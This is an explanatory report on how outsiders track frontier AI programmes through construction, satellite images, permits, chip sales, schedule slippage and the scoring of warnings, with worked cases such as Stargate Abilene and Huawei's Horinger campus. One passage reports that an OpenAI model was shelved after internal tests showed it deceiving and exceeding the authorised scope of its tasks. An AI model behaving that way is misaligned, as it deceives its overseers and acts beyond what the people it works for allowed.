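# Monitoring Frontier AI Programmes from Outside: Schedule Delays, Capability Milestones and Early Warning

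## What outsiders watch for, and what makes a warning useful

A frontier AI programme is the whole effort behind a leading AI model, from securing a site, electricity and chips to training, testing and release. A few companies run these programmes and do most of the work in private. Officials, academics and shareholders follow their progress through construction work, announced dates, test scores and legal filings. They want to know what a developer will have, and when, early enough to act.

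Such monitoring is possible largely because frontier AI development depends on physical infrastructure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this infrastructure is huge, visible and expensive, and that development also needs a steady supply of chips from a concentrated industry, so international oversight could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. The argument is strongest for the early stages of a programme and weakens as the work shifts from construction to software.

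### The stages of a programme

A programme passes through seven stages, but they overlap. A company may be building its next site while testing a model from the last one, and it may use a model in its own projects before testing ends.

A frontier AI programme begins with a site and a supply of power. Outsiders can follow construction through satellite images and building permits, and they have some time to do so. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of open data from a research institute that tracks the industry, puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites. Satellite images cannot show what the owner will do with the building, because a site of the kind that Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers looks the same from above whether it is used to experiment on models, train them or run them for customers.

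Chip makers publish their sales, so outsiders can see roughly how much hardware the whole industry is buying. Only the operator knows how many chips are in a given data hall and how many are switched on, so outside figures for a single site are estimates.

Outsiders can see little of pre-training, the long first phase of training on large data. They can see that a site large enough for the run is operating, and companies sometimes announce that a run has begun or ended. Outsiders don't learn of failed runs and restarts unless someone discloses them.

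Reinforcement learning is the later phase, which improves a model by rewarding good results. It is a form of post-training, which developers increasingly rely on to improve their models, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. Outsiders can see scores rise from one released version to the next, but not how much computing power the phase used. This matters for any monitoring method that relies on counting buildings, because reinforcement learning can run on chips that are already in place, so a model can improve without a new permit or delivery for outsiders to notice.

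Outsiders see the test results that the developer or an independent tester publishes, mostly scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the public learns what a model can do when the developer releases it or shortly afterwards, and that nobody outside knows whether developers assess their internal systems in the same way. Results for a model that is never released may therefore never be published.

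Internal use, when a developer's own staff work with a model that outsiders have not seen, is the hardest stage to follow. The length of this stage is the internal-external gap. A release brings customers, reviewers and critics, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that internal use produces no comparable signals. It contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies must send the US regulator their trial protocols before testing starts. Outsiders see only the occasional figure that a company volunteers, such as the share of its code that AI writes. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), developers keep to themselves some of the most informative signs that AI is automating AI research: how many experiments AI agents run and for how long, how often they fail, and what kinds of research problem staff hand over to them.

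Outsiders include both regulators and the public, but regulators may learn a good deal about developers' internal models that the public does not. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of these models, partly through non-public reports under rules in California, New York and the European Union.

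Release is the last stage and the easiest to observe, because the date is public and anyone with access can test the product. An outsider still cannot see whether the developer is holding back something stronger.

### Slippage, baseline dates and milestones

Outsiders can follow a large project by comparing what has happened with what was promised. To do this they need milestones, which are events that can be dated and checked, such as a roof completed, a training run finished or a test score reached. "Training is going well" is not a milestone, because it has no date and outsiders can't check it. An announcement alone is also weak evidence. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes sites where the images don't match the company's statements.

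The baseline date is the first dated promise or plan for a milestone. Slippage is how long after that date the milestone arrives, or is now expected to arrive. Suppose a company says in January 2026 that a data centre will open in June 2027, and in September 2026 changes this to December 2027. The slippage is already six months, although the opening is more than a year away. If the data centre does open in December 2027, the company can truthfully say it met its revised date, but the slippage is still six months.

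This is why delays should be measured from the first date promised. GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015), written by the audit office of the US Congress for government projects, separates the baseline schedule, which records the original commitments, from the current schedule, which staff update as work proceeds. GAO warns that without formal control over changes, staff may keep revising the schedule to match performance, and managers then lose sight of how the project is really doing. An outsider has even less protection, because a company can replace a date on its website without comment. GAO does allow a new baseline when the scope of the work changes, and a data centre that doubles in size halfway through is no longer quite the project for which the first date was set. In such cases, a careful monitor keeps the original date and notes the change of scope beside it.

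A late milestone does not always delay the programme. A task's total float is how late it can run without pushing back the finish of the whole project. A roof on a hall that the developer does not need until next year has plenty of float, but a power connection for the only site that can host the next training run may have none. GAO's auditors can ask for the full schedule, with its links between tasks, and calculate the float. People watching an AI company from outside can see that a roof is late, but they have to guess how much float it has.

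### Late, capable and risky are different things

Slippage indicates whether a programme is late, not how capable its models are or whether the risk is rising. Observers can easily confuse these three questions, for example by reading a delay as a sign of technical failure or a high score as a sign of danger.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described expectations of a major improvement over its predecessor. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported more deceptive behaviour in internal tests and a tendency to exceed the authorised scope of a task. Somebody who tracked only the release date would have recorded a setback and might have concluded that OpenAI was further behind than it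 was. The model's behaviour suggested greater risk, but the decision to withhold it from the public suggested less.

A risk indicator is a measured quantity that should change before a risk rises. The idea comes from business. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) contrasts it with a performance indicator, which records what has already happened. Its example is a firm that sells on credit. Last quarter's unpaid bills are a performance indicator, while the financial results of the firm's 25 largest customers are a risk indicator, because customers tend to get into financial trouble before they leave bills unpaid.

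In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI and add a standard for safeguards. They define a risk indicator as a measurable proxy for a risk, such as a model's performance on a specific task. Each indicator has a threshold, and once a model crosses it, safeguards must meet a minimum standard. Any two of the capability threshold, the strength of safeguards and the amount of risk society will accept determine the third. A rising test score therefore does not by itself mean rising risk, because better safeguards could offset it. But Campos and colleagues also say that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, which leaves capability as the main thing a developer can vary. If they are right, outsiders have some justification for treating capability as a rough guide to risk, provided they remember that they are doing so.

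An indicator also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of in advance. Campos and colleagues recommend looking for the others through open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of things to look for. This requires access to the model, which most outsiders get only after release.

### Four properties of a warning

A warning is a claim that a particular event will happen within a particular period. Without the period, no outcome can prove it wrong. Its usefulness depends on its lead time, its hit rate, its false-alarm rate, and whether anyone can act on it.

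Lead time is the time between the warning and the event. Beasley and colleagues advise working backwards from a bad event through the intermediate events to the root cause, since an indicator close to the root cause leaves the most time to respond. In an AI programme, the building site is close to the root cause and the published test score is close to the event. But an early signal also leaves more time for things to change. A half-built hall could be used for a wide range of models, or for none if the owner rents it to somebody else. Processing also reduces lead time. If a photograph takes a month to reach an analyst and another month to reach a minister, the minister gets two months less warning than its date suggests.

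Meteorologists have kept score of warnings for longer than most, and their definitions carry over unchanged. A guide to checking forecasts from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, works through an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

| | Rain fell | No rain fell |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 82 (hits) | 38 (false alarms) |
| Forecast of no rain | 23 (misses) | 222 (correct negatives) |

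The hit rate is the share of real events that the forecaster warned of, which was 82 out of 105 rainy days, or 78%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that drew a warning, which was 38 out of 260 dry days, or 15%. Judging a forecaster requires both rates, because anyone can reach a perfect hit rate by forecasting rain every day.

Writers often confuse the false-alarm rate with the false-alarm *ratio*, which is the share of warnings that turn out wrong. In the rain example this is 38 out of 120, or 32%. The confusion does harm mainly when events are rare. Suppose an analyst follows twelve developers for seventeen months and decides every month, for each of them, whether to warn of a sudden gain in capability. Such a gain follows only four of these 204 decisions, and the analyst catches three of the four while raising 20 false alarms. The hit rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate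 only 10%, which looks respectable. But 20 of the 23 warnings were wrong, a ratio of 87%, and the officials who received them may well have stopped reading. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events, because an analyst who never issued a warning would have been right 98% of the time and missed all four gains.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a missed event would do. CAWCR says deliberate over-warning can be justified for fog at airports. It also distinguishes a forecast's quality, which is how closely it matches what happened, from its value, which is how much it helps someone make a decision. For example, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value.

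A warning's value depends on whether anyone can act on it in time. Three months is too short for a government that needs a year to pass the law it would use, but it may be ample for one that already has the power to demand information. This is the practical reason for setting thresholds in advance, as both Beasley and colleagues and Campos and colleagues recommend. The argument about what to do can then take place before a warning arrives.

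### Who uses the warnings

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents an open database of large data centres and lists the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as its intended users. Rival developers can also read it, though they are not listed.

Governments have the hardest task, because outside evidence is least useful for the question they care about most. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that they need to know when to restrain development, and that this point comes before anyone builds either a directly catastrophic system or one that can automate AI research. They must also watch other countries, where they cannot order companies to report. Missing a real danger could do them great harm. A false alarm may matter little if the response is a request for documents, but a great deal if the response is a halt to training, so the same government can reasonably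 want a sensitive alarm for mild measures and a strict one for severe measures.

Investors need much less lead time because they can sell shares in seconds. They may also benefit from monitoring that provides almost no information about danger, because they care about delays themselves. GAO notes that delays typically lead to higher costs, and a data centre that opens late starts earning revenue later.

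Researchers rarely have to act on a particular day, but they need a record that others can check, with the original dates preserved, stable definitions, and misses listed along with hits. They cannot calculate a false-alarm rate unless the record also includes the months when nothing happened.

Rival developers want to know what a competitor will release and how soon. They have the staff and experience to interpret limited evidence better than most observers. They may respond by speeding up their own work, so a public warning about one programme could accelerate another.

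## Estimating computing capacity from sites, permits and chip supplies

Satellite images show a data centre being built, but not how much computing it does. To estimate that, an analyst has to find the site, work out how much electricity its computers can draw, and convert that figure into a number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the institute's free, open database, explains each step in enough detail for others to try it. Epoch AI also sells custom research. Commercial firms do similar work for clients. SemiAnalysis, for example, sells a data centre model that also relies on satellite images, according to FAS.

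### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI learns of most sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. The *New York Times* first alerted it to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi. Its researchers find others by accident, such as the Amazon site and the Microsoft site they came across while looking for a Meta site in Ohio. If they know only which county a site is in, they search free satellite images for large areas of freshly cleared land and compare any buildings with ones they have already identified. They recognised the Mississippi buildings because they looked like an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

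From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. According to FAS, a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse but frequent, and good enough to date the clearing of land and the completion of a roof. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. FAS puts their price at $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a small organisation can afford to watch a known site but not to photograph a whole country every week. Epoch AI sometimes adds video and thermal images from drones, which help show whether a finished building is running.

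### What the equipment and the paperwork reveal

Cooling equipment is the most informative of the three features. Computers turn the electricity they use into heat that the operator has to remove, so cooling capacity indicates the IT power, which is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. Chillers and cooling towers usually stand beside the building or on its roof. Amazon's standard design is one exception. It has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it, although such a building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

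Backup generators indicate how much load the operator plans to protect if the main supply fails. Operators often install enough to carry the whole site at its peak, so adding up the generators' capacities gives the site's peak power. But some install far fewer, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI sites, so a low total may mean only that the operator accepts some risk of interruption.

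A substation shows how much power a site can draw from the grid, and it is often completed shortly before a large increase in capacity. A site may also generate its own electricity, so the substation doesn't set a firm limit on its power. Cleanview, a company that sells monitoring data, found permits for gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 MW at Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that OpenAI uses. Cleanview's satellite images indicate that the turbines took 13 months to build and were finished in January 2026.

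Permits provide much of the information that images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. It may also include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name. Building permits and tax agreements sometimes give completion dates. However, all these documents record plans, which the owner can change after filing. A new image of chillers on their foundations is better evidence of what exists today, even if it gives a less precise estimate of power than the permit does.

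Companies volunteer some figures too. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, published the site's power capacity and chip count in a 2024 report. Grid operators announce large new customers, and Elon Musk has posted about his company's Colossus sites in Memphis.

### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI's first formula converts cooling equipment into IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

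Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, in addition to heat from the computers. Epoch AI then multiplies the IT power by a further ratio, the peak power usage effectiveness, to get the power of the whole facility. It assumes a ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the biggest cloud and internet companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

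One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, provided a test of the cooling model. It has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by standard industry conversions. The two figures agree impressively well, but they measure only cooling capacity. With an overhead of no more than 1.2, the formula would put the building's IT power at 175 MW or higher, whereas Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, lists 79 MW per building. Presumably Google installed a lot of spare cooling, or Epoch AI had other evidence that it trusted more. An analyst who measures the towers correctly may therefore still misjudge the computers' power by a wide margin.

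The second formula converts IT power into chips:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power that a single chip draws, which manufacturers publish. The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14. For non-Nvidia chips, it uses a combined overhead of 1.74, taken from an Nvidia server. When a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, Epoch AI works backwards from that number to the IT power, and it trusts this result more than an estimate based on cooling equipment.

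A thousand old chips and a thousand new ones are very different amounts of computing, so Epoch AI converts everything into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the total performance:

H100-equivalents = chip quantity × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the peak speed of one H100 on 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. Peak speed is a theoretical maximum, and real workloads achieve only part of it.

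### One building in Abilene

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists eight buildings, each with an IT power of 103 MW, a figure Crusoe reported. Epoch AI estimates that Building 1 holds about 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. This count can be checked against the power. A chip of this generation draws roughly 1,200 watts, and multiplying by the combined overhead of 1.74 gives 2,088 watts. Dividing 103 MW by 2,088 watts gives about 49,300 chips, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate.

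Each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 50,000 of them perform 2.5 × 10²⁰. Dividing by the speed of an H100 gives 126,000 H100-equivalents. The database, which starts from less rounded numbers, lists 127,000. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the building and its contents cost $3.9 billion.

Strictly speaking, a GB200 is a pair of B200 chips on one board. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry who quote a number of GB200s usually mean single B200s, so it counts each one as a single chip. An analyst who took the name literally would estimate twice as much computing capacity from the same announcement.

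Epoch AI used chip deliveries, a company announcement and an image of the site to estimate when Building 1 began to operate. Oracle, which owns the chips, started delivering them in June 2025, and Epoch AI judged three months long enough to install 50,000. Crusoe announced on 30 September that the first phase was live. An image from 26 September shows many cars parked neatly beside Building 1, but trucks and construction equipment beside Building 2. Epoch AI therefore counted only Building 1 as fully operational from that date, and Building 2 from 24 December, the completion date in a state filing.

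Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished in March 2026, and an analyst relying on images might have counted them then. But on 22 April Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operating in Abilene, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI allowed another month and counted buildings 3 and 4 from 23 May. In September an Oracle executive told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW each. This matches the estimate from Crusoe's figures and supports the arithmetic, but Oracle and Crusoe are partners in the project, so their figures may have a common origin.

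The entry now lists all eight buildings as operational, with 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI added the last two before anyone had confirmed that they were operating. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI estimated that Building 3 had taken another seven months from that point, and added seven months to March. The entry's own date for Building 3 implies an interval of eight months, which would move the last two buildings from early to late November. The comparison is sensible, but anyone who quotes the site's "current" capacity should know that a quarter of it is estimated by comparing two photographs.

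### How large the errors are

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW. Product specifications suggest that errors could be larger, because the same cooling unit can deliver between half and twice the predicted capacity, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and in other cases they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. However, it had adjusted the model to fit the reference values, so those comparisons are weaker evidence of accuracy.

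Several sources for one site can narrow the range. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, including cooling. Some came from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. That is close to the 144 MW obtained by multiplying the 103 MW of IT power by 1.4. Few sites have attracted this much attention, so Abilene is closer to the best case than the typical one.

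The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW for a single building. Epoch AI caught the mistake because the figure was implausibly high for a building of that size, but it might have missed a misidentification that only doubled the estimate.

Site databases also omit facilities that nobody has found. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. When it launched the database in November 2025, with 13 American sites, the share was about 15%. The latest version has 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power. Because a rising total partly reflects better searching, following the same group of sites over time is a safer way to study trends.

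The missing half is unlikely to include many of the largest sites, because they attract news coverage and occupy a lot of land. Epoch AI suspects that many sites below 100 MW could together add a significant amount of capacity. It sets a lower size threshold for sites outside the United States to reduce the American share of the database, so the database does not simply list the largest sites in the world.

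### What chip sales and spending add

Epoch AI uses chip sales to estimate the world's total computing capacity, which it needs to work out how much of that capacity its satellite images cover. The images alone cannot provide the total because they don't show the size of what Epoch AI has missed. The Decoder reported in January 2026, in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, that the sales database draws on financial reports and analysts' estimates because manufacturers often do not publish exact numbers. The total includes chips in hidden buildings, but it also includes chips sitting in warehouses, which count as sold before anyone switches them on.

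Sales data also help to identify the chips inside a particular building. FAS cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips are hard to determine from satellite images. This is true of images alone, so Epoch AI also looks at what the owner has been buying. If a Google building opened in early 2026, Epoch AI assumes it contains a mixture of the two latest generations of Google's own chips, allowing three months between sale and installation.

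The ownership figures are themselves estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its chip ownership data starts from Nvidia's disclosures that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides this half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then makes small adjustments based on each company's capital spending. It calculates on this basis that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI does not use xAI's holdings to estimate what is in xAI's buildings, because it worked out those holdings by studying the buildings.

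Capital spending offers a rough check on announcements. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking. If a company claims to have filled a gigawatt but its accounts show a fraction of that sum, somebody else paid for the hardware or the data halls are partly empty. The conversion is imprecise because costs vary with the hardware, the negotiated price and the local labour market. Company accounts also rarely separate one site from another.

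Financing data can help show whether companies will be able to pay for sites that are still only planned. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies must cover such a gap by borrowing, raising money from shareholders or drawing down savings, so their plans come to depend on lenders and investors, who may become unwilling to fund them. Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic nonetheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. A failed bond sale could be an early sign of delay, but this evidence gives little reason to expect one soon.

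### Why longer lead times may slow the growth of computing stock

Money and construction come together in an argument by Epoch AI that growth in the computing stock of AI companies will slow. In this argument, lead time means the period from planning a project to deploying the model that it makes possible, rather than the interval between a warning and an event. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, because bigger projects run into slower kinds of work:

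| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

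Epoch AI thinks longer projects will slow growth because investors, unsure of the returns, will pay for only one step at a time. They will wait to see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next step, so a longer project also postpones that decision. When Epoch AI made the argument, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and the total was multiplying by 2.2 each year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay it until around 2035.

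The argument depends on investors having to wait. Epoch AI concedes that better benchmarks, or a better understanding of how computing translates into economic value, could persuade them to commit earlier. Lead times can also shrink, as xAI showed when it completed its first Colossus site in 122 days. A project of that size typically takes up to two years. Epoch AI says the effect could be half as large as it expects, but is confident of the direction. It adds that the argument applies to a company's whole stock of hardware, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share of their chips.

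Construction since then has not obviously slowed. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This doesn't refute the lead-times argument, because one site is not a company's whole stock and work on the record-breaking sites of 2026 began well before that year. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, the current record holder, until the second half of 2027, after which the record returns to its trend. If it doesn't return, the lead-times argument will look much stronger.

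Outside observers have more time to notice a site that takes three years to build than one that takes four months.

### Horinger: estimating with few permits

The United States is an easy place to estimate computing capacity because local governments put many permits online. Analysts can still make estimates without most of these permits, as they have for Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents in three working buildings.

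Epoch AI had to rely more on satellite images here. A satellite records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. Epoch AI used these traces to decide that Building 1 was operating in June 2025. In March 2026 it saw condensed water vapour above some of that building's cooling towers, but none above Building 4, where a crane was still standing. It did not count Building 4 until May, when coloured traces appeared on its fans and cars were parked in front. It excluded one whole zone of the campus because that zone lacks the dense cooling that AI chips need.

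A local government announcement gave a date of around 23 September 2026 for Building 2's completion paperwork. Epoch AI allowed three months after that for installing servers, so it expects the building to open in late December.

Epoch AI checked its estimate against other equipment on the site. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Xataka's Spanish account of the findings, reports that Epoch AI calculated a capacity of 286 MW for the four densely cooled buildings that are open or nearly open. The estimate based on the substation was 304 MW, and the one based on the backup generators was 230 MW. The database lists the same four buildings at only 216 MW because Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the racks are full. That percentage is a reported average for the whole Horinger development area, not for Huawei's buildings. If Huawei fills all its racks, the site has about a third more computing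 capacity than the database lists.

The type of chip matters even more. Xataka reports that Epoch AI used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Horinger has 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Abilene has 2.6 times as much computing per megawatt. An analyst who measured Horinger's power perfectly but assumed that it held Nvidia's latest chips would estimate its capacity at about 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. That error is much larger than the usual error in measuring power.

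Outsiders cannot estimate China's computing capacity from its buildings alone. Tom's Hardware observes that China can put up a one-gigawatt data centre shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. One reason is limited high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's usable supply in 2026 at 73 times Huawei's. Chip production is therefore often a better guide than construction to a Chinese site's capacity over the next two years.

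Official totals are of limited help in checking satellite estimates. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that the Horinger area has 62 data centre projects and about 150,000 petaflops of installed computing. Epoch AI's satellite estimate for Huawei alone works out at 160,000 petaflops. The two figures could both be right, because chips process 16-bit numbers at roughly half the speed of 8-bit ones and the official total doesn't state a number format. Until someone establishes that format, the official total neither confirms nor contradicts the satellite estimate.

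### From capacity to capability

Even with an accurate estimate of a site's capacity, an observer needs to know who uses the site to judge what a particular developer can do. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, although SpaceXAI owns it, so crediting the site to its owner would overestimate SpaceXAI's capacity and underestimate Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance only as a possible owner and user of the chips at a site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Users also change. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but moved the additional capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took an adjacent 900 MW site.

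If a company discloses the total power of its data centres, analysts can estimate its computing capacity without working out which buildings it uses. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's published power total to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI is less sure of Anthropic's total.

Computing centres also tend to run below full capacity. Epoch AI puts their average power consumption at 60–80% of capacity. The share of capacity doing useful work may be much lower in China, where chips in computing centres are busy less than 30% of the time, according to an estimate by the technology company Tencent cited in ABC Color.

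Forecasts of new capabilities depend heavily on whether a site trains models or serves them to customers, and images cannot show which. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that the company intends to use them to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train on them. Without that report, the installation could look like preparation for a huge training run.

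Capacity sets an upper limit on training compute. If Building 1 in Abilene ran a single training job for two months at 30% of its theoretical speed, it would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The whole campus could perform eight times as many. The lower limit is zero, because all the chips may be serving customers. A developer can also do a smaller run without a new building. Epoch AI estimates that a thousand rented H100s could perform around 10²⁴ operations in two months, the same order of magnitude as the training of DeepSeek-V3.

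Across the industry, models have become more capable over several years as computing has increased. The relationship is much weaker from one model to the next, because developers also improve their methods and change how they divide their hardware between pre-training, reinforcement learning and experiments. For example, Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model.

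## How late data centres run, and how well delays are forecast

Data centres often open later than planned. In September 2025 an industry database listed 11 GW of capacity as due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW arrived on time, according to *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) cites a milder estimate for 2025 from Currence, which also sells data: more than a quarter of expected capacity missed its completion date, and developers quietly postponed another 10% of projects. The two companies counted different projects in different periods, so the figures don't show that delays are getting worse.

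### Three measures of delay

The simplest measure is slippage, counted in days or months from the baseline date, but the same slippage can mean very different things. A site planned for 17 months that takes 23 is six months late, and so is a site planned for four months that takes ten. The slip ratio tells them apart:

slip ratio = actual (or currently forecast) duration / planned duration

The figure is 1.35 for the first site and 2.5 for the second. Neither measure is much use halfway through a project without an up-to-date forecast of the completion date, which developers have but may not publish.

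Outsiders can make their own forecast with a method that Walter Lipke, who managed software projects for the US Air Force, introduced in *Schedule Is Different* (2003). Project managers already had an index that divided the work done by the work planned to date. Lipke's objection was that this index always returns to 1 when the work is finished, however late that is. He measured progress in time instead. The earned schedule is the point in the plan at which the work now finished should have been finished, and two formulas follow from it:

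index = earned schedule / time elapsed

forecast duration = planned duration / index

A project with an index of 0.5 has taken two months to do each month's planned work. The forecast assumes that the same pace will continue. This is a strong assumption for a building site, because the first hall may need cables and pipes that later halls can share, so the later halls may be faster to build.

### Nebius in New Jersey

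The developer DataOne is building a 300 MW campus in New Jersey for Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstruct the project's progress from satellite images and the companies' public statements. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data centre forecasts.

In March 2025 DataOne planned to deliver 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. In June it acknowledged a first delay. In September an executive said the 50 MW building was about to be delivered, but images from that month show workers installing only enough rooftop chillers for 25 MW. DataOne delivered the first 25 MW in about October. Workers were still installing the second batch of chillers on 15 December, and SemiAnalysis estimates that the full 50 MW was completed in January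 or February 2026.

To apply the formulas, an analyst can count months from the middle of March and read "July" and "September" as the middle of those months. The plan was then for 25 MW at month 4, 50 MW at month 6 and 100 MW at month 9.5. By mid-December, which was month 9, about 25 MW was running, the amount planned for month 4. The index was therefore 4/9, or 0.44, and the forecast time to 100 MW was 9.5/0.44, or about 21 months. On that forecast, 100 MW would be reached in December 2026, a year late.

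| Date | Months elapsed | Capacity running | Earned schedule | Index | Forecast for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | 7 | 25 MW | 4 months | 0.57 | 17 months |
| Mid-December 2025 | 9 | 25 MW | 4 months | 0.44 | 21 months |
| Just before the second 25 MW | 10.5 | 25 MW | 4 months | 0.38 | 25 months |
| Just after the second 25 MW | 10.5 | 50 MW | 6 months | 0.57 | 17 months |

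The forecast improves by eight months at once when the second 25 MW starts up, although workers had been installing it for weeks. Data centre capacity is added in large blocks, and between blocks the index falls every day even if construction is going well. An analyst can give partial credit for unfinished work. If half of the second block was in place in mid-December, the earned schedule was 5 months and the forecast 17 months. However, the analyst then has to estimate from a photograph how close the rooftop chillers are to completion.

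Calculating the index only when a new block starts running is safer. DataOne's index was 0.57 both times this happened, so the work was taking about 1.75 times as long as planned. The two values match exactly partly by luck, because the dates are known only to the nearest month.

The measured delay also depends on the choice of baseline. If "by July" meant the end of July, the mid-December forecast falls to 19 months, and if it meant the beginning, the forecast rises to 24. Knuhtsen and colleagues also mention a target of four months for the whole first 50 MW, which doesn't fit the September date in their timeline. Against that target, the slip ratio for the 50 MW is 2.6 instead of 1.75. Counting from DataOne's June announcement, which moved the first delivery to August, would have given two months of slippage in October instead of three.

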